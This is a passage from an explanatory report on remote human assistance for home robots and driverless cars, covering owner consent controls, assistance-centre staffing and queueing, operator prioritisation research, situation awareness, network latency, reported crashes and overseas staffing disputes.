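smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the service, says that the owner must then let the employee in by voice or phone. The rings around the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected. AI News' *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches* adds that the owner can end a session at any time. However, Ynetnews' *NEO* describes an app in which owners set time windows when operators may take control. A window alone would be much weaker protection than approving each connection, because an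 owner who allowed access from nine until noon might not know when somebody was looking.

Owners can also mark rooms as off-limits. According to Ynetnews, this keeps the robot out while a person is controlling it. According to smartmania.cz, the robot never enters such a room, so it can't clean a bathroom that the owner has marked off-limits. 1X also promises to blur people in the video, but smartmania.cz points out that letters on the table would still be visible.

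Another choice is what happens to the recordings. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a social contract in which early buyers provide data from their homes so that the robot can improve. The company says in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* that customers can opt out.

Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (last updated 28 October 2025), anyone who accepts the terms also consents to the company's privacy policy. Customers do this once, when they place the order. It should not count as permission for an employee to look around their kitchen months later, which is why the separate approval for each live session matters.

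Most of these controls belong to the owner, who may not be the person at home. The owner can also operate NEO from anywhere with a phone and a virtual reality headset. A flatmate, child or carer could therefore be in a room with a robot that the absent owner is controlling. A coloured light may warn them, but it isn't a request for their consent. Anyone in the room should at least be able to stop the robot, even if they have no authority to give it a new task.

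### A robot with three conflicting orders

Suppose the owner of a home robot is at work and has marked the bedroom as off-limits. Police bring a warrant to the manufacturer's office and order an operator to have the robot enter the bedroom and open a drawer. The assistance centre tells the robot to stay on its charger while lawyers read the warrant. The owner gets an alert and orders the robot to switch off. A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar imagined a similar case, in which police make the robot search a wallet.

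The police want an operator to control the robot's movement, override the owner's rule about the bedroom and replace the robot's chores with a search. The operator can normally control its movement only in a session that the owner has approved. The centre has no authority of its own to change the rule or the mission. Whether a warrant can give it that authority is a legal question.

The outcome also depends on how the software enforces consent. If the robot accepts a connection only after the owner approves it on their phone, the centre can't immediately do what the police want. If the check runs on the company's servers, an engineer might be able to bypass it. 1X's promise that its staff can't connect without permission is compatible with either design. Even if the check runs on the robot, the manufacturer might be able to remove it with a software update.

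1X's *Privacy Policy* lists responding to lawful requests and legal process among its reasons for using personal information. This could cover handing over an existing recording. Sending a robot through somebody's bedroom to make a new one goes much further, and a customer who accepted the policy may not have expected it.

The orders from the centre and the owner are compatible, since the robot can switch off while on its charger. It should do that, or at least keep still, until someone with the power to settle the dispute has settled it. The police can still search the bedroom later, in person if necessary, but nobody can undo a search that turns out to be unlawful.

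The answer would be different if the police wanted the robot to look for an owner they believed had collapsed at home. The owner could die if the robot kept still. Owners could give the emergency services permission in advance to use the robot, but only to find an injured person.

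## How are the people organised, and how many robots can one person help?

An assistance centre has to answer individual robots and keep a whole fleet running, and one person can't easily do both. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* therefore divides the work between two roles. A remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time. A fleet manager keeps an overview of all the vehicles, decides which requests are most urgent and passes them on. Companies had published little about how large centres work, so the framework draws on 21 earlier publications and is better read as a design than as a description of a real centre.

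| Task | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Remote operator | Approving a manoeuvre, or identifying an unknown object |
| Remote driving | Remote operator | Steering a vehicle whose driving software has failed |
| Remote intervention | Mostly the remote operator | Ordering a safe stop |
| Monitoring | Both | The operator watches one vehicle, and the manager watches the fleet for delays and error messages |
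| Communication | Mostly the fleet manager | Telling passengers about a delay |
| Emergency handling | Mostly the fleet manager | Taking an emergency call and contacting an ambulance |
| Fleet management | Fleet manager | Rerouting vehicles and sending them to recharge |

The framework groups remote driving and remote intervention under "remote control". It also includes a field operator, who goes to a vehicle that nobody can help from a distance and drives it by hand or removes it.

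The main reason to separate the roles is that understanding a scene takes effort. Someone who turns from a map of 200 vehicles to one blocked street needs time to work out what is happening there, and meanwhile loses track of the other 199. In a small fleet, one person might still hold both roles. The framework also leaves open whether a fleet manager should be able to order an emergency stop. Giving the command takes only a moment, but the manager may not be able to see from an overview of the fleet whether the vehicle would stop on a railway crossing.

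### Waymo's two tiers

Waymo divides its assistants by the difficulty of the work. Ordinary assistants answer the questions that cars send. The senior US team, called the Event Response Team, deals with collisions and the police, collects data for reports to regulators, and arranges towing. It therefore does much of the emergency handling and communication that the framework gives to a fleet manager. It is also the only group that could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

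Waymo's centres are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where outside companies manage them under Waymo's supervision. If one centre has an outage, software sends its requests to another. This backup is weaker for emergencies because the Philippine centres don't do the Event Response Team's work.

According to Waymo's letter, applicants need at least five years of clean driving history and must pass criminal record checks, drug tests, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. New assistants attend lectures, watch experienced colleagues, practise in simulations and then handle live requests under supervision. They must pass a separate test for each type of request, and all assistants retrain every six months. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course.

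A Waymo assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain before returning to live work. This keeps people who may repeat an error away from live work, but it also gives them a reason not to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. Aurora puts more emphasis on reporting. Interiano writes that the company investigates whether changing its software or procedures could prevent an error, and that it forbids retaliation against staff who report safety concerns.

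Waymo measures assistants by how often they are correct and how long they take. The two can conflict, because checking a school bus's lights a second time delays the answer. Motional also measures how quickly its staff resolve a request.

A centre has to employ many more people than it has on duty. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, so it would need to employ roughly 300, before allowing for holidays and illness. Breaks increase the number further. May Mobility's main shift runs from 9:45 to 18:00 with 80 minutes of breaks, so each assistant is available for 84% of it.

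### Why 43 cars per assistant says little about autonomy

On 17 February 2026 Waymo reported that about 70 assistants on duty, including the Event Response Team, supported a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the figure as a clue to how often the cars need help. Human Progress goes further and argues that it shows the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human help.

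The ratio shows that people aren't secretly driving the cars. Waymo's fleet covers about four million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 are moving at any moment, too many for 70 people to drive.

How often people help is a different matter, because it also depends on how long an answer takes and how much of the time the assistants are idle:

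answers per hour = assistants × share of time spent answering × 3,600 / seconds per answer.

Waymo has not published a precise figure for either number. It says only that an answer reaches the car within seconds, on average. The table compares two possibilities that fit this description.

| | Busy assistants | Mostly idle assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 10 | 30 |
| Share of time spent answering | 50% | 5% |
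| Answers per hour | 12,600 | 420 |
| Miles driven per answer | 1.9 | 57 |

So the same 70 people could be helping once every two miles or once every 57. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers, so the cars send more requests than people answer. If the cars resolve 80%, people answer one request in five.

A ratio can also reflect caution or regulation. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule. Under the original rule, a company would have needed the same number of operators per vehicle however good its software was.

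Waymo's ratio may also have changed since February, when the company was carrying paying passengers in six US cities. By 1 September it served 13 metropolitan areas and had not disclosed the exact size of its fleet, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

The request rate is missing because all seven companies refused to disclose it, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports. May Mobility argues that companies' figures are not comparable because nobody has standardised them. Waymo says that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging its cars, since a car may request help even when it could safely continue without it.

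Both arguments have some merit, but neither justifies publishing nothing. Figures that can't be compared between companies can still show whether one company's cars are improving. Waymo says its cars send far fewer requests per mile than they used to, and it tracks requests by city and time of day, so it could show the trend. If raw request counts are misleading, a company could publish how many requests a person answered and what share of those answers changed what the car did. Markey also asked for that share.

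### Fan-out and the queue

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can serve well enough. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood. The ratio of robots to people on duty may be lower than the fan-out because the fleet keeps staff in reserve, or higher because it is giving poor service.

A simple calculation gives an upper limit. If a robot works alone for an average time T between requests, and each request takes a person time s, then

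maximum fan-out = (T + s) / s.

A robot that works alone for 119 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a maximum fan-out of 120. But a centre can't run at this limit because requests arrive unevenly, and a person with no spare time falls behind during each busy spell and never catches up.

Take an invented centre with 3,000 of these robots. They send 1,500 requests an hour, and at one minute each, this is enough work to keep 25 people busy. Call this load a and the number of assistants c. If requests arrive independently and the time each one takes varies randomly, a formula that the engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges gives the chance P that a robot has to wait:

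P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

With 30 assistants, P is about 25%. The mean wait, counting robots that don't wait at all, is

P × s / (c − a) = 0.25 × 60 seconds / 5 = 3 seconds.

The robots that wait spend an average of 12 seconds in the queue. The next table shows what happens with more or fewer staff.

| Assistants | Robots per assistant | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
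|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 115 | 78% | 47 seconds |
| 28 | 107 | 46% | 9 seconds |
| 30 | 100 | 25% | 3 seconds |
| 35 | 86 | 4% | 0.2 seconds |

The robots are equally good in every row, but their fan-out is 115 or 86 depending on how long they can wait. A company that advertises a high fan-out should therefore also publish its waiting times.

Large pools of staff are much more efficient than small ones. Suppose the centre divides its 30 assistants into ten groups of three, each allowed to answer only one type of request. If each group gets 150 requests an hour, the mean wait rises from 3 seconds to 84 seconds, because one group can have a queue while another has nothing to do. Separate certificates for each type of request, like Waymo's, can lengthen waits in the same way unless most assistants hold several.

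The formula's weakest assumption is that requests arrive independently. The San Francisco power cut gave many Waymo cars a reason to request help at the same time. If requests at the hypothetical centre quadrupled to 6,000 an hour, its 30 assistants could answer only 1,800 an hour, and the backlog would grow by 4,200 an hour. After ten minutes, 700 robots would be waiting, and a robot joining the queue then would wait about 23 minutes.

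If the surge lasted an hour and requests then returned to normal, the centre would need 14 hours to clear the 4,200 waiting requests, because it could reduce the backlog by only 300 requests an hour. The backlog would clear much sooner if robots solved their own problems and withdrew their requests.

Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are at each centre. If necessary, it can call in more people, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce demand by making fewer robotaxis available.

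### Who gets help first?

When several robots need help, the simplest rule is to take the requests in order of arrival. This treats all requests equally, but it may leave a car blocking an ambulance while somebody handles an earlier request about litter. A better rule would compare how much good a person could do by helping each robot.

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of which robots operators should help as a "restless bandit" problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing which slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to play, and "restless" means that the machines keep changing even when nobody is playing them. In the paper, the machines are delivery robots, each travelling through a series of waypoints. At each step a robot may reach the next waypoint, stay where it is or develop a fault. A robot with a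 fault stays stuck until an operator helps it.

In practice, there are too many combinations of robots and faults for a computer to work out the best choice for each one. A robot with seven waypoints can be in 15 states: working or stuck at each waypoint, or finished. Nine such robots have 15⁹ combinations, or about 38 billion.

Dahiya and colleagues avoid this by scoring each robot separately. If the centre charged a fee for each step of an operator's time, helping a robot would be worthwhile at a low fee but not at a high one. The robot's score, called its Whittle index, is the fee at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good. With three operators, the centre helps the three robots with the highest scores.

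The score measures how much a person's help would achieve, so a robot that is still moving can rank above one that is stuck. This might happen if the moving robot is approaching a place where it often fails but where a person could easily guide it.

The method requires each robot to be "indexable", meaning that if a robot is not worth helping at one fee, it is not worth helping at any higher fee. Between 94% and 99.9% of randomly generated examples were indexable, depending on how heavily the calculation discounted future costs.

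In simulations small enough to compare with the best possible policy, using the scores to choose which robots to help led to costs at most 13% higher than under that policy. This method also did better than the simpler rules in larger simulations. For nine robots and three operators, each choice took under two microseconds, compared with about a minute for a method that looked two steps ahead.

The method sometimes falls short of the optimum, which is unsurprising because Wang, Liu and Wang showed that no score based on each task alone can always put a queue in the best order. A more serious limitation is that the centre must know each robot's chances of success with and without help. Dahiya and colleagues also assume that all operators are equally good and that robots fail independently, which would not hold in a power cut. They did not test the method with real operators.

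### Learning priorities from a person

A centre that doesn't know these probabilities could copy an experienced operator's choices instead. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, had people manage four simulated robots, few enough to watch at once. Software recorded which robot each person chose to control and learned to give every robot a score. It assumed that a person chooses robot i with probability

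e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the robots).

A robot whose score is one point higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The scores are relative, so if a person helps robot A, this means only that A seemed to need help more than robot B, which may have needed help too.

In a test with a simulated operator and 12 robots, the software chose the same robot as the operator 79% of the time. A version that treated every robot the operator didn't choose as not needing help did so 32% of the time.

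Twelve people each supervised 12 robots in a video game, where the robots had to reach a goal without running into hazards. The robots did significantly better when the software chose which one the person controlled. Participants also found the job easier, rating it 4.5 out of 7 instead of 2.9. They felt more successful too, but this difference mostly disappeared once they saw their scores. The software also improved the results in a small demonstration with three real robots, though the only operator was one of the researchers.

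The software learned different habits from different people. One participant preferred to take over near the goal, where that person's robots tended to fail, and another near the health packs that robots had to collect. This is useful if each operator has their own robots, although the software would also learn to overlook the problems that the operator overlooks. In a shared centre, someone would have to decide whose habits to copy.

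Swamy and colleagues first tried highlighting the robot that seemed to need help most, leaving the person free to ignore the suggestion. People found this confusing and preferred the software to switch them between robots automatically. Automatic switching calls for caution, because it gives the operator little chance to notice trouble elsewhere.

### Help that also trains the robot

If robots learn from the help they receive, the best robot to help now may be the one that will learn the most. Fleet-DAgger, the method that Hoque and colleagues developed, uses people's corrections to retrain the control software that all the robots share. It measures success by the return on human effort:

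(M / N) × R / (1 + H).

Here M is the number of people, N the number of robots, R the total reward the robots earn by completing tasks, and H the total time people spend helping. The return rises if the robots complete more tasks or need less help.

The most successful version helps stuck robots first, then those whose software is most uncertain, then those at high risk of getting stuck. At the very beginning, however, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because the software is still so poor that a freed robot would soon get stuck again. People do more good at that stage by demonstrating the task to robots that can still move. This is sensible in a laboratory, but a driverless taxi service could not leave its stuck cars where they are.

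With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, this version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The supervisors were programs, so they never got tired or needed time to understand a new scene. In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed blocks, and the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people's inconsistent choices distort the measure of uncertainty. If there are two equally good ways to push a block and people choose between them at random, the measured uncertainty rises even though the software doesn't need help.

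*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2026) describes a larger arrangement with physical robots. Two people supervise 12 robots that practise tasks such as inserting test tubes. A teleoperator stays at a console and takes control through a virtual reality headset when a robot gets into difficulty. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets their workspaces and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs the teleoperator.

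This division of work resembles the one between a remote operator and a fleet manager. Training a good teleoperator can take months, so it would be wasteful to have one walk around putting test tubes back. The floor operator also learns where the robots tend to fail and can recreate those situations to give the robots more practice.

The robots retrain on the teleoperator's corrections and on their own attempts, after another model cuts out the parts of those attempts where a robot was idle or causing a failure. After this training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four tasks and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks in the same time as before. With equal amounts of human correction, adding the filtered attempts raised success rates by 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the corrections alone.

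These results are good evidence that helping robots can reduce their need for further help, but weaker evidence about fan-out. Six robots per person is far below Waymo's 43 cars per person, but these robots were still learning and needed somebody on site. The comparison also tests the filter, so it doesn't show how much the division of labour contributed.

### When software sorts the requests or answers them

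At Waymo and Tesla, software decides which person helps which car. Neither company says whether a trained AI model makes these choices, and simple rules could be enough.

HELP provides better evidence of AI sorting. A model with about two billion parameters examines images from each robot and predicts whether the robot needs a person to take over. If it predicts that the robot does, the teleoperator gets a notification, just as when the floor operator presses the key. A second model assists the teleoperator when commands arrive late or go missing.

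There is less evidence that AI answers requests without a person. AT&T's proposed centre could send a robot a stored repair that nobody had reviewed, and Cognicept was training software to try a fix before involving an operator. The seven car companies' letters describe people answering the cars' requests, but Markey had asked about human operators, so a company that also used AI would have had little reason to mention it.

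In HELP, the floor operator can override the model's judgement and send any robot to the teleoperator. This protects against problems the model misses, provided the floor operator sees them. A person can realistically watch 12 robots in one room, but not 3,000 cars.

The model may also miss the kinds of failure that the floor operator misses. It is trained on moments when the operator pressed the key and on samples of robots working normally. If the operator overlooks a kind of failure, some instances of it could end up among the normal samples, and the model would learn to classify it as normal.

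AI that answers robots' requests needs closer oversight than AI that only sorts them, because a wrong answer may send a car past a stopped school bus, while a bad order makes some robots wait. A centre could start by letting AI answer only harmless questions, such as whether a car needs cleaning, and have people answer those where a mistake could hurt somebody.

Regular audits would also work differently, because a person's mistakes are scattered, while a model may misread the same unfamiliar sign every time. If it did so in 200 of 100,000 answers, reviewers checking a random 1% would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one case. So this kind of mistake is easier to find than a rare human slip, but it could affect many cars before anyone finds it.

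The centre would also have to plan for the AI failing. Suppose AI answers 90% of the invented centre's 1,500 requests an hour. The remaining 150 are probably harder. If they take three minutes each, they would keep seven or eight people busy, so a staff of ten could handle them. If the AI then stopped working, those ten people would receive all 1,500 requests an hour. At an average of one minute per request, they could answer 600 an hour, and the queue would grow by 900 an hour. To run safely with so few staff, the centre would need people it could call in quickly, or a way to take most of its robots out of service.

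## How well can people judge a situation from a distance?

Fan-out calculations assume that whoever takes a robot's request can understand the scene well enough to answer it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is harder from a desk than from a driver's seat. As drivers move, they judge distance partly from how nearby objects shift against the background. A forward camera shows less of this shift, and poor image quality removes other depth cues. Street sounds reach the operator in poor quality, if at all, and compete with office noise. The operator also cannot feel the car brake or tilt.

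A remote assistant also has not seen what happened before they connected. A driver who has been on a street for two minutes may remember that a cyclist went behind a parked van, while an assistant who has just connected sees only the van. Waymo's assistants can rewind the video to see some of what they missed, but this takes time.

Sensors can also show an operator things that a driver would miss, such as an object in the dark. But adding sensors doesn't always help, because people can only pay attention to so much at once, according to *Still Not Solved* (Rea and Seo, 2022), a review of interfaces for controlling robots from a distance. One commercial tablet interface puts its sensor data on separate tabs, which makes each screen easier to read, but the operator has to keep switching tabs to see all the data. Even expert crews, with several people operating one robot, struggle to avoid collisions.

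Researchers call a person's understanding of a scene "situation awareness". The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Suppose a crowd is blocking the road. A driver may reasonably edge forward if the people are crossing slowly, but not if they are standing around somebody who is hurt. A remote assistant can see the crowd clearly on camera and still be unsure why it is there.

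### How long does it take to understand a scene?

The time a person needs to understand a scene is separate from network latency and usually much longer. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. Participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to place the cars well, and at least 20 seconds to judge their relative speeds.

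In older field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on rough ground, remote operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds when the vehicle couldn't identify the cause. The difference may be partly because problems that a robot can't identify are harder for people too. Still, it suggests that including a clear reason in the request for help could save far more time than a faster network.

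Waymo's assistants answer within seconds on average, probably because most of the car's requests are narrow. An assistant can check whether a bus has its lights on without working out where every other vehicle is going. But an assistant who looks only at the lights may miss something important that the request didn't cover.

Distraction can also slow people down. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) tested this in a simulation where potential operators helped vehicles while doing a second task. The second task made them slower to finish helping but not slower to react, so a centre that timed only how quickly its staff picked up requests would not have noticed the effect.

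### Remote drivers in Las Vegas

The best evidence from real streets concerns remote driving. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) covers 24,221.5 kilometres driven by 14 trained remote drivers in Las Vegas. The drivers worked for Vay, a car-sharing company that supported the research and employed two of the three researchers. They used a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, and heard the traffic through headphones. They drove only in daylight and dry weather, on roads with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour.

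Over roughly their first 600 kilometres of remote driving, drivers became less likely to brake, accelerate or steer abruptly. Their average speed rose for the first 300 kilometres and levelled off after about 400, at 21 to 25 kilometres per hour. These figures are imprecise because there were only 14 drivers, but they suggest that even people with at least three years of ordinary driving experience need a lot of practice to drive remotely.

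Hans and colleagues also found that drivers trained for a particular area averaged 110 kilometres between sharp left steering movements, compared with 19 for drivers who had received only general training. However, the area-trained drivers drove repeatedly on the same nine kilometres of streets, while the others drove in an area with 1,767 kilometres of streets. The difference may come from the streets themselves, or from knowing them well, rather than from the training.

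These results may not carry over to remote assistance, because an assistant who labels an object or approves a path doesn't need to steer smoothly over delayed video. Hans and colleagues also didn't measure situation awareness, stress or workload, so a driver could have scored well while overlooking a pedestrian who never stepped into the road.

### Approving a left turn in fog

An experiment at the German Aerospace Center comes much closer to what a remote assistant does. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people to help a simulated driverless shuttle bus turn left at a busy junction. The bus had stopped because it wasn't receiving information from the traffic lights. Participants watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, waited for a suitable gap and pressed a button, and the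 bus then made the turn by itself.

Each person did this 24 times. The researchers varied the camera position. In some trials they added fog that cut visibility to 25 metres, and in others they drew boxes around the road users that the bus had to give way to.

Fog led to more collisions. The boxes reduced collisions, and with them on, people did about as well in fog as in clear weather. People decided faster when looking straight down on the junction than when looking from above and behind the bus, but the camera position had no significant effect on collisions overall.

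The boxes may be less useful on a real road. They depend on the vehicle's own perception, and a failure of that perception may be why the vehicle needs help. If its software fails to detect a cyclist in the fog, no box will appear, and an assistant who has come to rely on the boxes may miss the cyclist too.

People who decided faster had more collisions, and people took longer to decide when the boxes were on. Schrank and colleagues therefore advise against giving remote assistants time limits or urgent tasks. Participants chose their own pace, so the experiment doesn't prove that rushing them would cause collisions. But Waymo and Motional both measure how quickly their assistants work, and this result gives them good reason to check whether the fastest ones make more mistakes.

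The collision rates are weak evidence about real services. The simulated bus went ahead with turns that ended in a collision, whereas a real vehicle might have refused or braked. Participants also faced no consequences for taking risks, and none were professional remote assistants.

### Choosing a path, drawing one or giving a command

People find it easier to choose a path than to draw one. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people with no experience of remote operation guided simulated cars through roadworks. One to four cars requested help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. They used three methods: choosing from paths the software suggested, clicking a series of waypoints, and drawing a path by dragging the mouse.

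| Method | Workload (out of 20, lower is better) | Usability (out of 100, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 6.1 | 82 |
| Clicking waypoints | 8.0 | 65 |
| Drawing a path | 9.7 | 58 |

Drawing also left the most requests unfinished, especially with four cars. Across all three methods, average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. This suggests that a person can handle several requests at once, but with more effort and worse results.

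Suggested paths had an advantage partly because they needed less work. At the normal zoom level, getting a car through took at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawing. Colley and colleagues also assumed that the car could still plan a reasonable path and only lacked the confidence or legal permission to follow it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would notice if every suggested path were bad.

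A remote operator can also give the car a command such as "bypass from left" and let it work out the details. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) showed a prototype of this kind to 14 experts, 12 of whom had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely. The experts clicked through prepared screens in which a car met a police roadblock, a busy junction or an obstacle such as a fallen tree.

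Thirteen of the 14 thought that guiding a car by commands was realistic and desirable. One estimated that commands would be enough in seven out of ten cases and that the rest would need manual driving. These are only opinions, because nobody controlled a moving vehicle or compared the prototype with another method.

The experts' comments are more informative. Many wanted to control the cameras themselves, and several wanted a rear view before ordering a U-turn. One particularly liked a display of the road signs that applied at the car's location, because an operator arrives "from nowhere". Another didn't know whether "progress slowly" would move the car a fixed distance or make it creep forward and stop. Even an operator who understands the street can give a bad instruction if they misunderstand how the car will carry it out.

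### The delays that companies report

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. The table gives the one-way figures from his office's report.

| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 from assistant to car | None listed |
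| Nuro | 200 | None listed |
| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad (medians) | None listed |
| Zoox | None listed | 333 |

Tesla's missing figures matter most, because its operators can drive the cars directly.

No standard sets a maximum latency for remote assistance. The Transportation Research Board's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving* finds no minimum standards for operators' response times, staffing levels or training either. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no research has identified a dangerous level for remote assistance.

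Even for remote driving, researchers disagree about how much delay is acceptable. Jernberg and Andersson (2025), in *Operating in the Unknown*, report that some studies find delays above 170 milliseconds harmful, while others find 300 manageable for a skilled operator, or 500 for simple tasks at low speed. Researchers agree more widely that continuous driving becomes impossible above 700 milliseconds.

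Jernberg and Andersson also analysed what drivers noticed about latency in four of their own experiments. In three of them, 114 people drove in simulators with total delays of between 74 and 289 milliseconds. Of the 88 who weren't told that the delay would change, only three mentioned a change in delay. Others blamed tiredness or the controls, or thought they were getting better with practice. In the fourth experiment, 18 people remotely drove a real vehicle around a test track. Most noticed that something was different when the round-trip delay reached 495 milliseconds, but at least one noticed no difference.

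Jernberg and Andersson conclude that people adapt to moderate delays about equally well whether or not they know about them. But people are poor at detecting delays, so a remote driving system should measure the delay and warn the driver, rather than rely on the driver to notice that the connection has become unsafe.

Some people in the simulators were so upset when a child ran out from behind a bus that they missed the next hazard. The same may well happen to remote assistants. If so, an assistant who has just dealt with a serious crash should have a break before the next request.

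### What a delay means in metres

Suppose a remote driver is moving a car at 10 miles per hour, the highest speed Tesla allows its operators, when somebody steps into the road. It takes half a second in total for the image to reach the driver and the brake command to reach the car, and the driver takes one second to react. Since 10 miles per hour is about 4.47 metres per second, the car travels

4.47 × (0.5 + 1) ≈ 6.7 metres

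before it starts to brake. A person in the driver's seat with the same reaction time would travel about 4.5 metres, so the network adds about 2.2 metres.

Network latency is only part of the delay a remote driver faces, because the vehicle can add its own. In a test of remote driving over a 5G mobile network, the combined delay from the network and the steering system reached 750 milliseconds. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) considers that system safe only below 20 kilometres per hour (about 12 miles per hour).

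The same half-second matters much less if the car has stopped and is waiting for an answer, because it covers no distance. Waymo's extra latency abroad adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, if the delay is similar in both directions. This is small compared with the several seconds an assistant may need to look at the scene.

The scene can change while the car waits. A cyclist riding at 17 kilometres per hour covers about one metre in 0.2 seconds and 47 metres in ten seconds. If an assistant takes ten seconds to approve a turn, most of the danger comes from the time spent deciding, so a faster connection would barely reduce it.

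How quickly an answer becomes outdated depends on the question. "These cones close the left lane" will probably still be true a minute later, but "there is a gap in the traffic" may be false within a second. Even network delay matters when judging a gap, because a car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers 5.6 metres in half a second. It is safer for the assistant to approve a turn and for the car to choose when to make it, provided its sensors can detect the oncoming traffic.

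### Tesla's three reported crashes

By late July 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA three crashes involving remote operators, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The first two happened in July 2025 and January 2026. In the third, a Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. A remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a tree stump at two miles per hour.

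Latency is an unlikely explanation for the Houston crash. At two miles per hour, half a second of delay plus a second of reaction time adds only about 1.3 metres of travel. Walford's summary doesn't give a cause, but the operator may not have seen the stump, perhaps because of the grass or the camera's field of view, or may have misjudged its distance.

Three crashes are far too few to show a pattern, and nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate, because the company won't disclose how often its staff intervene. The rate would be one crash in 100 if they had driven cars remotely 300 times, but one in 10,000 if they had done so 30,000 times. Even a reliable rate would be hard to interpret, since operators take over only after everything else has failed, often in awkward places.

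The count may also be incomplete. The Houston report was the first in which Tesla listed the operator as remote in the form's standard field. A search of that field alone would have missed the other two crashes.

### The dispute over overseas staff

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses remote assistants outside the United States. It disclosed at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that it has staff in the Philippines. Markey's office calls the practice risky because the delay is longer, foreign laws may apply to the data, and these assistants need only a local driving licence.

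Waymo replies that its assistants only advise the cars, and that it vets every assistant and requires each to hold a driving licence. It also argues that network quality matters more than distance. Markey's office responds that Waymo's own figures undermine this, since latency is two-thirds higher abroad.

Waymo's overseas connections are slower, as the office says, but this is a weak argument against having overseas staff handle ordinary requests. The cars are often stationary when they request help, and an extra tenth of a second in each direction is a small part of the time it takes to get an answer. The argument would be much stronger if the overseas staff drove the cars or had to time gaps in traffic. Waymo already reserves crashes and contact with emergency services for its US team.

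The objection about licences is stronger, because an assistant who can see a road sign clearly may still not know what it means locally. But a licence is a crude test of this knowledge. Somebody who passed a driving test in Michigan may not know every rule in Texas, and the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was working in Michigan. A licence also tests whether a person can physically drive. Motional employs a few assistants who can't get one because of a disability that may not affect how well they interpret a street.

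A car's cameras record people who never agreed to be filmed, so it matters which country's laws protect those images. This worry about foreign data laws is separate from how well people judge a scene, so better training would not remove it.

A direct test of the overseas assistants' judgement would compare error rates between centres on the same types of request, including hard ones such as hand signals and unusual signs. Waymo already measures how often its assistants are correct, so it could probably make this comparison. It would need to compare similar mixes of requests, because the US team handles the most difficult cases and could make more mistakes for that reason alone.

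## What happens when help does not come, or stopping is dangerous?

Even an excellent remote assistant can't help a robot that has lost its connection, or one that gets the answer too late. A robot that relies on remote help therefore needs a plan for managing without it. A complete plan has five steps:

1. The robot sends a request for help.
2. It waits, up to a time limit.
3. It sends the request again, or the centre passes the case to somebody with more authority or better tools.
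4. If nobody can help in time, the robot enters a minimal risk condition.
5. Someone goes to the robot and repairs it, drives it away or tows it.

A car can request help before or after it stops. On a freeway, it may send the request while still moving and stop only if no answer arrives in time. At a junction, it has usually stopped already, so if no answer comes, it can either stay in the lane or move somewhere better on its own.

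Suppose a car standing in a traffic lane has a chance h of being hit in each minute, and moving to the shoulder alone carries a chance m of causing a crash. If the car expects to wait W minutes for an answer, moving is safer when

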